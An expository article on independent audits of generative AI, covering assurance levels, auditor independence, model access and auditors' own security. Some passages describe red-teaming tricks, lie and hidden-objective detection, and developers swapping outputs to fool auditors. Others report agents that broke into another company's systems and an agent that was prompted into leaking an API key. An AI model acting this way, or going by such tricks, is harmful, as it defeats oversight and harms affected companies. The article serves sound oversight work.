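# Independent audits of generative AI before release and monitoring after it

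## What an independent audit of generative AI is

An independent audit of generative AI is an examination in which people outside the developing company check a system, or the company's claims and practices, against stated criteria and give a reasoned conclusion. Generative AI is software, chiefly chatbots, that produces text, images, sound or code on request. The companies that build it also test it, and they report the results and the model's risks in a system card published when the model comes out. But a company about to launch a product has commercial reasons to judge it leniently, and it keeps much of the evidence to itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that some of this evidence should stay confidential, so they want auditors to examine it on the public's behalf.

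Suppose a company lets an outside team examine a new chatbot for the three weeks before its release. According to the draft system card, the chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for instructions on self-harm. The team has accounts on the unreleased product and a few internal documents, and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists what the company may hope to gain in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation of safety claims, independence of method and extra expertise. The conclusions the team can draw depend on the kind of examination it carries out.

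### Model, system and the kinds of examination

The audit team has to decide whether it is examining a model or a system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the product people use, which includes the model, its standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and the routing that may send different requests to different models. If the model answers a request about self-harm but a filter blocks the answer, testing the model alone makes the product look worse than it is. It is more worrying when an audit makes the product look better than it is. This can happen if the company loosens the filter a month after release, a kind of change auditors call configuration drift. The model is the same, but the earlier result no longer describes the product.

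An evaluation is a systematic measurement of what a model or system does. Suppose the team sends the chatbot 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions and it refuses every one. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, here 0.3%. This result supports the company's claim, but it is still compatible with 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests, and it applies only to requests of the same kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they test, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. It also separates capability evaluations, which measure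 performance on tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a chatbot that knows self-harm instructions but declines to give them has the capability without the propensity.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might discover that a chatbot gives instructions it would otherwise refuse to give when the request is written as a scene in a novel, ten messages into a conversation. One success proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the system fails, because the tester was looking for the worst case. Finding no weakness is only weak evidence that none exists, because the result depends on the tester's skill.

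In an audit, the team would take the 99% claim as its criterion and use both kinds of evidence to judge it. It would also check which version the company tested, whether the company's own test requests were a fair selection, and who could overrule the safety staff. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience of auditing hiring software, as a New York City law requires. They want criteria precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. The auditor can run tests directly or verify the tests and records that the company submits. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on verification, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be impartial enough to judge how rigorous those tests are. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Some direct testing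 seems necessary for a chatbot whose maker chose its own test requests.

An impact assessment starts from the people whom the system will affect. The most relevant kind here is a sociotechnical impact assessment, which considers the setting and how the system is used. The team might interview school counsellors and learn that lonely teenagers could come to depend on the chatbot at night, a risk that refusal rates would not reveal. The assessment produces an open-ended list of risks or impacts in order of priority, while an audit ends in a determination such as pass or fail. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes an audit as comparing a product with clearly stated expectations, and an impact assessment as a freer inquiry into the consequences of using it.

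Usage is looser than these definitions. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) include both "compliance audits" against a set standard and "risk audits", which are open-ended inquiries into how a system works. They argued that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance for language models, which had too many uses and too few settled standards. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI audit" for work with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, the practice hardly existed at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They accept as one early example a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, but place it on the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. Most of what outsiders do today is evaluation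 or red teaming, even when it is announced as an audit.

### Before release and after it

If the team finds the novel-scene weakness in its second week, the company can repair the filter before users encounter the problem. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models and that the developers dealt with them before launch. By contrast, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits usually came after a deployed system had already harmed people.

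Three weeks of testing cannot reproduce what a large public will do with a chatbot. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that inputs shift over time, people change their behaviour in response to what the system tells them, and unplanned uses appear. Their example is Tay, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

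Monitoring after release lets the auditor observe real use and real changes, but people encounter failures before the auditor does. It is also difficult. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the auditor must decide which uses are reasonable enough for failures to count against the system, and that a single average across teachers planning lessons and programmers writing code may describe neither group. Repairs must also be made quickly, without time to fully retrain the model.

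People can also reach opposite verdicts on fairness from the same data if they apply different criteria, as happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group.

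Before monitoring can work, therefore, somebody has to set the criteria, keep the records and decide who receives an alarm. Mökander and colleagues make this point about continuous monitoring, which requires a plan that can be verified only by examining the company itself. The team with three weeks would do well to spend some of that time on the plan.

### Who does the work, and who counts as independent

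Auditors classify examiners by their relation to the developer. The developer is the first party. A second party is its contractor or customer, such as a hospital that tests the chatbot before buying it. A third party is an assessor that the developer neither owns nor controls. This last definition leaves open whether the developer may pay the assessor. If the company pays the outside team in the example and can dictate its methods or withhold its findings, the team is a second party. If the contract leaves those decisions to the team, it is a third party despite the fee. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, notes the same uncertainty about hired consultants, whom some people call third parties although their pay may disqualify them as "external" overseers.

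Other definitions are stricter. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of auditing under European law, counts all contractors as second parties, including the Big Four accounting firms, and requires that a third party have no contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues accept auditors who have no contract with the company under audit or, where the company pays the fees, auditors with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that can choose methods and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds, can run and repeat the tests, and can continue the work over time.

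Which of the people and organizations doing this work count as independent auditors depends on the definition. They include non-profit evaluators such as METR; commercial firms, from Deloitte and PwC to specialists such as BABL AI; academics; journalists; civil society groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League; and government institutes.

| Body | *Addressing the regulatory gap*: no contract with the developer | Lam and colleagues: no contract, or strong safeguards | Adan and colleagues: free to judge and publish, able to repeat and continue |
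|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that the developer pays | No | Yes, with safeguards | Only if the contract leaves publication and retesting free |
| Non-profit evaluator with contractual access before release | No | Yes, with safeguards | Only if it can publish and go on to test later versions |
| Academics, journalists and civil society groups using the public product | Yes | Yes | In part: they can publish, but the developer can close their accounts |
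| Government institute | Yes, unless it signs a contract for access | Yes, with safeguards if it signs one | Depends on its computing power, funds and role |

Developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so by individual contract, so the no-contract rule excludes nearly everyone who can test a chatbot before its release. It admits people who mostly see the finished product from outside. Lam and colleagues and *Outsider Oversight* both note that such work is not conventionally called auditing. That convention undervalues the work, since journalists and academics exposed some of the best-known failures of automated systems. The broader definition includes pre-release testers and makes their independence a question of their contract terms. That question is more pressing for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

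Being a public body does not by itself make an evaluator independent either. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the test and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, but they stress that this leaves open whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. The institute's participation and co-author credit do not show that it had authority over the test.

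### Origins

Audits of generative AI take their basic form from financial audit, in which an outsider with access to confidential books gives an opinion that investors and lenders can use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and colleagues, recounts that when companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand "around the computer". Pressure to audit the accounting systems directly grew only in the 1970s, after a fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law on corrupt practices. Much outside testing of chatbots still doesn't examine the system directly. The practice of examining goods before sale comes from product testing, and it was often introduced after a disaster. The United States, for example, made approval of drugs before marketing mandatory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Makers of medical devices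 also watch for problems after sale. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for their income.

Mökander and colleagues trace the study of algorithm auditing to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and others. Outsiders did much of the early work, on systems already in use. The Gender Shades study found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men in commercial face-analysis software. At the time, the US standards institute's regular tests of face recognition did not measure demographic differences. In 2020 Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed an internal audit before launch, by employees who could see training data and intermediate models and could still recommend abandoning the product. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper also led by Raji,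 emphasized the weakness of internal audits, noting that companies had suppressed inconvenient findings by their own researchers. After surveying audit systems in other industries, it concluded that audits alone would probably not produce accountability. Much would depend on who selects and pays the auditor, what access and standards the auditor has, and what happens to the findings.

### Governance, model and application audits

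Language models complicated auditing because one company trains a model and many others build products on it. To address this, Mökander and colleagues proposed three layers of audit in 2023, which differ in what the auditor examines, what access the auditor has and what the audit produces.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews the company's management and quality controls, compiles records of how the model was developed, and identifies who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, to staff, premises and internal documents. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private, though regulators and downstream developers may receive parts of it.

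A model audit takes place after initial training and before release. It covers at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness. The auditor needs access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes, and reports on the model's limits. These reports need careful reading because a test result may not apply to every use. For example, a high percentage score on TruthfulQA, a test the scheme recommends with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

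An application audit checks whether a particular product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use. It also assesses how the product affects people, before release and continuously afterwards. Auditors often need access only to the product's inputs and outputs. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the audit made public. They would make governance and model audits compulsory for all developers of language models and use application audits more selectively.

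The results of each layer of audit are meant to inform the others. If the model audit of the chatbot finds weak refusals in long conversations, an application audit of a tutoring service built on the same model should check whether the service limits session length. The service should send its logs back to the developer, and a governance audit should establish that somebody there reads them. The scheme fits less well where a company uses a powerful model internally and never releases it, because the model audit uses release as its reference point and the application audit presupposes a product. Three years later, Brundage and colleagues treat internal use as a source of risk in its own right and apply the audit to the whole organisation.

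## Choosing what to audit and how much certainty to seek

Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The parties still have to agree whose question each audit will answer, which risks and how much of the company it will cover, and what would count as passing. They also have to decide how certain the answer needs to be, because greater certainty requires more time, money and access.

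### The question, the risks and the criteria

Brundage and colleagues argue that one kind of audit cannot serve very different purposes equally well. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot needs to know whether it is safe enough for patients, and can tolerate some error. A government that has signed an AI agreement with a rival needs to know that the rival's companies are not cheating, so it has to assume that somebody may be hiding something. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), outlines a draft US method that would suit the hospital, in which an organisation builds tests from its own objectives. Such tests fit the buyer's question closely, though another buyer may find the results hard to use.

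Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes help with cyberattacks or weapons. Unintended behaviour includes an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. Information security covers the theft of a model or of users' data. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise from interactions between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. By their reading, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the first three fully and the last in part. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover the last at all, so an auditor who worked only from those two laws could pass a chatbot without checking whether lonely teenagers come to depend on it.

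Within each category, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. But existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much of its content, so a company with a vague policy may face an easy audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement even on which risks are important. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role.

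Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such an audit checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. Until better standards appear, auditors can at least write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. They also need the freedom to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

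### Why examine the whole company

An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means looking only at a company's most visible or best-behaved system. Auditors might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but never be shown its internal coding agent, which has wider permissions and weaker filters. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that had not been released to the public. An audit limited to public products would not have covered those models.

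Loosened filters are one form of configuration drift. A company might also add web search after the audit, or send some users to a different model at busy times. Or the auditor may have tested a trial version whose settings never matched the live product.

Components that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse to write a complete program for breaking into a network, yet carry out ten harmless-looking steps that an agent then combines. Audits intended to examine whole systems can still miss this problem. Many of the audits in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* relied on existing tools that gather evidence about components.

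The remaining error is to mistake strong product security for strong company security. A company might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public safeguards, so the audit's findings about those safeguards don't apply to the stolen copy. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

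To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence on the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Evidence on hardware can reveal computing time that the company can't account for, which may point to a training run the auditor doesn't know about. Evidence on governance, such as who wrote a safety document and what that person stood to gain from it, helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence.

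### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The readiness column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
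| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records, past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, matching the audited model to the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
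| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same depth, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice site inspections | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

A team with three weeks to test an unreleased chatbot is working at AAL-1 at best. It might report that it found no evidence that the chatbot reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. To reach that conclusion, the team has to accept the company's statements largely without checking them, and the conclusion soon goes out of date. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likened this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. That comparison overstates current practice, since most outside evaluators cannot switch off filters or compare unreleased versions.

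At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect carelessness, cherry-picked test results and gaps between written policy and practice. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 puts every company activity in scope and should expose most concealment, although a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to detect cheating by a rich and determined organisation, for example under an agreement between the United States and China.

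AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can do it now and it adds evidence to the company's self-assessment. AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, because the most capable systems are the least understood and outsiders learn little about a company from an AAL-1 audit of one of its systems. A leading company could be defined as one that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

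Cost is part of the reasoning. The authors estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They are not neutral about demand for audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduces a non-profit institute that seeks to make frontier AI auditing universal, and some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. These ties are a reason to seek other estimates of costs and benefits, but they don't make the distinctions between levels less useful.

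The top two levels are out of reach mainly because an auditor must know that nothing important is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can disable a safety feature in moments. It is very difficult to prove that neither has happened, and the proof has to hold from day to day. The records that would reassure an auditor are often the ones the company has most reason to protect. Cryptographic methods may one day let a company prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but they are still too slow to use at scale.

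Deeper audits began in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations and a secure environment on its own site. A pilot still falls well short of AAL-3, which requires years of engagement and the authority to examine any area of concern.

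### What the industry body leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, sorts outside assessments by three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In the earlier example, a company claims its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for self-harm instructions. For confirmation, an outsider would rerun the company's test, examine its design or check whether the results justify the decision to release. For robustness, the outsider would use a different method, perhaps hiding the requests in scenes from a novel. For supplementation, a psychologist might help the company's team write better tests.

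Each of these approaches has limits. A review of a test's design won't reveal a programming error in the software that ran it, and company documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they work in practice. Robustness work requires both subject knowledge and testing skill, and few people have both. Supplementation can improve safety a great deal, but a psychologist who designs tests for the developer's internal use is doing a contractor's work and is therefore a second party.

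An auditor needs both the Forum's functions, which describe the assessor's job, and an AAL, which describes how far others can trust the conclusion. Rerunning a company's tests for three weeks and rerunning them with months of access to its records both count as confirmation, but they justify different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues would not accept confirmation alone, because they want auditors to set their own measures of success.

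The Frontier Model Forum says its report excludes broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. In its account, developers choose when to engage assessors and how deeply. The report starts from thresholds for severe harms such as help with weapons, so it does not cover emotional dependence or how a company makes decisions under commercial pressure. The Forum planned a follow-up relating its functions to established terms for testing and accreditation, but its *Publications* page listed no such work as of September 2026. Many of the page's entries concern biological, cyber or nuclear risks.

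### Weak points in the framework

Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to harms that they can link directly to a company's action or inaction. They set aside structural effects, including gradual loss of skills and "economic transformation generally", which would include job losses. There is a practical case for this, since an auditor can hardly fail one company for a change in the labour market that the whole industry causes. They also checked their four categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered everything except cases without frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, and cases without very significant harm. But the database records events, and people lose skills slowly, so the check could not have shown whether structural effects matter.

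The boundary is also hard to maintain for skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite company figures that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If engineers no longer understand that code, a structural effect has become a safety risk inside the company. They call the AAL scheme's audit scope the most expansive in the literature, but object that it does not test staff understanding. They would have auditors select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people could not, work on it would stop until they could. The evidence they offer is indirect. Human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. Still, the AAL-2 auditor already interviews staff, so adding this test would mainly require new criteria rather than new access.

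An audit that covers more areas also has less time for each. Four risk categories and three kinds of evidence make twelve areas to examine. Five auditors working for three months could give each area little more than five weeks of one person's time, with nothing left for the connections between areas. METR's pilot handled this by limiting itself to one kind of risk at four companies, that AI agents would act against their developers' intentions. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to specialise if the field as a whole covers everything, which works only if somebody keeps track of what each audit left out. A sensible compromise is to survey the whole company briefly, examine the most worrying areas in depth and list the remaining areas in the report.

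Readers can easily mistake a level for a safety grade. An AAL-2 audit may conclude, with moderate confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but nearly all their sample conclusions are favourable, which adds to the confusion. Similar wording in other schemes makes it worse. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-step "assurance rating" that does grade the system. A 2 on that scale means that the auditors had adequate access and found that the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. A company could therefore advertise "level 2" under one scheme while failing under the other. An audit report should print the level and the finding together, and give separate levels where, for example, the evidence is strong on misuse but weak on security.

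### Scoping an audit for a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry wants to adopt a general chatbot in two languages, with the ministry's own instructions and medicines database. Clinic staff would first use it to draft letters, and patients would later ask it about symptoms and doses. The audit should determine whether patients can use the service without a clinician checking each reply.

The auditors should put unintended behaviour first, because a wrong dose can kill a patient. They should also examine how the chatbot responds to patients in distress, and how well the ministry and the developer protect medical records. They can spend less of the budget on misuse for weapons, since the ministry's version may add little to what the public chatbot already offers. The ministry should commission a separate study of whether clinicians lose skills, because an audit of the developer would not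 measure that.

The audit covers the service as patients will use it, together with the parts of the developer's work that could undo a good result, including how it approves updates, controls filters and stores records. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for developers, and it does not cover organisations that only build on a developer's model. They add that an audit of a product built this way is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. The ministry therefore needs evidence about both its own service and the company that supplies it.

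The ministry should set the criteria before testing starts. One might be 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 answers about doses contains an error that clinicians judge dangerous. To support that claim, the auditors need about 3,000 independent questions in each language if they find no such error, and roughly 4,700 if they find one. Another criterion might require the developer to give notice before changing the model or its filters, so that the ministry can repeat the tests.

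AAL-1 is enough while clinicians read every letter before it goes out. Before patients use the service directly, the ministry should require AAL-2, because AAL-1 cannot show that the audited system is the one patients will receive or that the developer follows its own release rules. AAL-3 would protect better against deception, but no ministry can wait for it. Since an AAL-2 audit may cost $1 million or more, several ministries could share one audit of the developer and pay separately for tests of their own services. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments specify the level, the risks and the auditor's accreditation in their purchasing rules. If the developer refuses the access that AAL-2 requires, the ministry should use the chatbot only to draft letters.

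## Getting access, data and computing power

The developer of the health ministry's chatbot holds most of the evidence that an AAL-2 audit needs, so the auditors should agree on access before setting a timetable. They will probably get more access if they link each request to a question they can't answer without it. For example, a request for the last six months of filter settings is harder to refuse than a demand for "full access".

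### What an auditor can ask for

| Item | Question it can help answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the product | How often does the chatbot give a dangerous dose? | The auditors may be seeing a different version from the one patients get |
| Versions without safeguards | What would the model answer if somebody got past the filter? | Results overstate the risk to ordinary users |
| Reasoning traces (text a model generates before its answer) | Did the model treat the request as a test? | A trace can omit what actually led to the answer |
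| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Does the model still have an ability that it normally refuses to use? | Few auditors have the skills, and a leak would be serious |
| Training data | Did the test questions appear in training? | Nobody can read all of it |
| Logs of real use | What do patients ask, and in which language? | Logs contain private information |
| Internal documents | Who approved the release, and on what evidence? | Written policy may differ from practice |
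| Staff interviews | Do employees follow the written policy? | Employees may fear the consequences of speaking freely |

Some items are much more useful in pairs. Suppose the complete product gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 requests, and the same model without its filter gives them to 200 in 1,000. In that case the filter provides nearly all the protection, and the auditors should find out who can change it. From the product's outputs alone, they would see the low failure rate but not how easily it could rise.

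### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors' access is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model they can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines black-box access as sending queries and seeing only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as logits (the raw scores from which it picks its next word) or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access includes the weights and the model's design. The paper also counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access, but other people use the term for the model alone. A contract should therefore list what the auditor can access. It should also state which safeguards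 are switched on, because the labels don't cover that.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which requests will make a model fail. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, and use them to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also briefly train a copy of the model on examples of the forbidden behaviour. If the ability returns after a few examples, the refusal training had hidden it rather than removed it.

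Some experimental evidence supports this view. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only query access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the game does not show which of them mattered.

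### Whether more queries can replace deeper access

Developers resist opening their models, so auditors need to know whether more queries could make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

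In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A lending model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

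An auditor can estimate the gap in approval rates between two groups from a model's outputs, but the precision depends on the number of queries. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the difference is up to √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.1. Reducing that upper limit to 0.01 takes 10,000 queries.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitute inputs that changed the answer but kept it plausible. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its other resources. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the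 output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so cheating remained hard to detect even with deeper access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

In the third task, which used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly less than a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, which scored 0.92. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers only for Mistral, the smallest of the four models.

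Those high scores apply to the kind of lie in the researchers' source data, which came from models instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, the probes did no better than about chance for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new lies, probably because they had learned details specific to the first kind. An auditor with deep access could therefore be very confident in a lie detector that fails on the lies the audit most needs to catch.

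Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, and that audit rules should specify all three. The first task supports this better than the other two. More queries are a fair substitute for internal access when an audit measures error rates, but a poor one when it checks whether the company has swapped the answers. The numerical results won't transfer to a commercial chatbot, because two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, the deepest access tested did not include weights or training data, and the size of a probe is a poor guide to the cost of running a large model thousands of times.

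### Keeping the developer's secrets safe

Developers have real reasons to be cautious. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything it shows to outside evaluators because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even query access to work out features of a model, extract training data and train imitations.

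Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate each danger for six types of access, from simple queries to computing infrastructure, and assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The ratings are informed judgements about what could go wrong, drawn from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. The authors call the severity levels indicative. Google supported the project. The countermeasures follow ordinary computer security principles. For instance, an evaluator should have only the permissions a task requires, and only while the task lasts.

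The most direct method is for auditors to work on the company's premises, using its machines, and take out only what the company has cleared. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But according to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, and the researchers could not query the primary model involved.

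In remote execution, auditors send their tests or analysis code to the company, which runs them on its own servers and returns the results. This lets auditors measure the model's activations without holding a copy of its weights. However, the company sees the tests and could train later models to pass them, a risk auditors can reduce by keeping some questions back for a second round. Auditors also have to trust that the company ran the code on the right model.

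Cryptography could help auditors confirm which model produced an answer. A company would publish a digital fingerprint of its model's weights and, with each answer, supply a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Auditors could check the proof without seeing the weights. Once such proofs are fast enough for large models, auditors could use them to detect the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task far more reliably than with a probe. They still wouldn't know whether patients get the same model unless the company also supplied proofs for the live service.

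### How an auditor keeps secrets, and how it can fail

For now, most arrangements depend on the auditor's own discipline. METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers, and they work on a secret copy of the analysis software. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and the policy warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room-booking screen that reveals a client, or confirming that METR does not have access to some model.

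These measures did not prevent two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The application, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted an agent to reveal the key METR used to pay for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy usage and produce many odd error messages. The developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit.

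In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could reveal unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive material had got in by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or read any private data.

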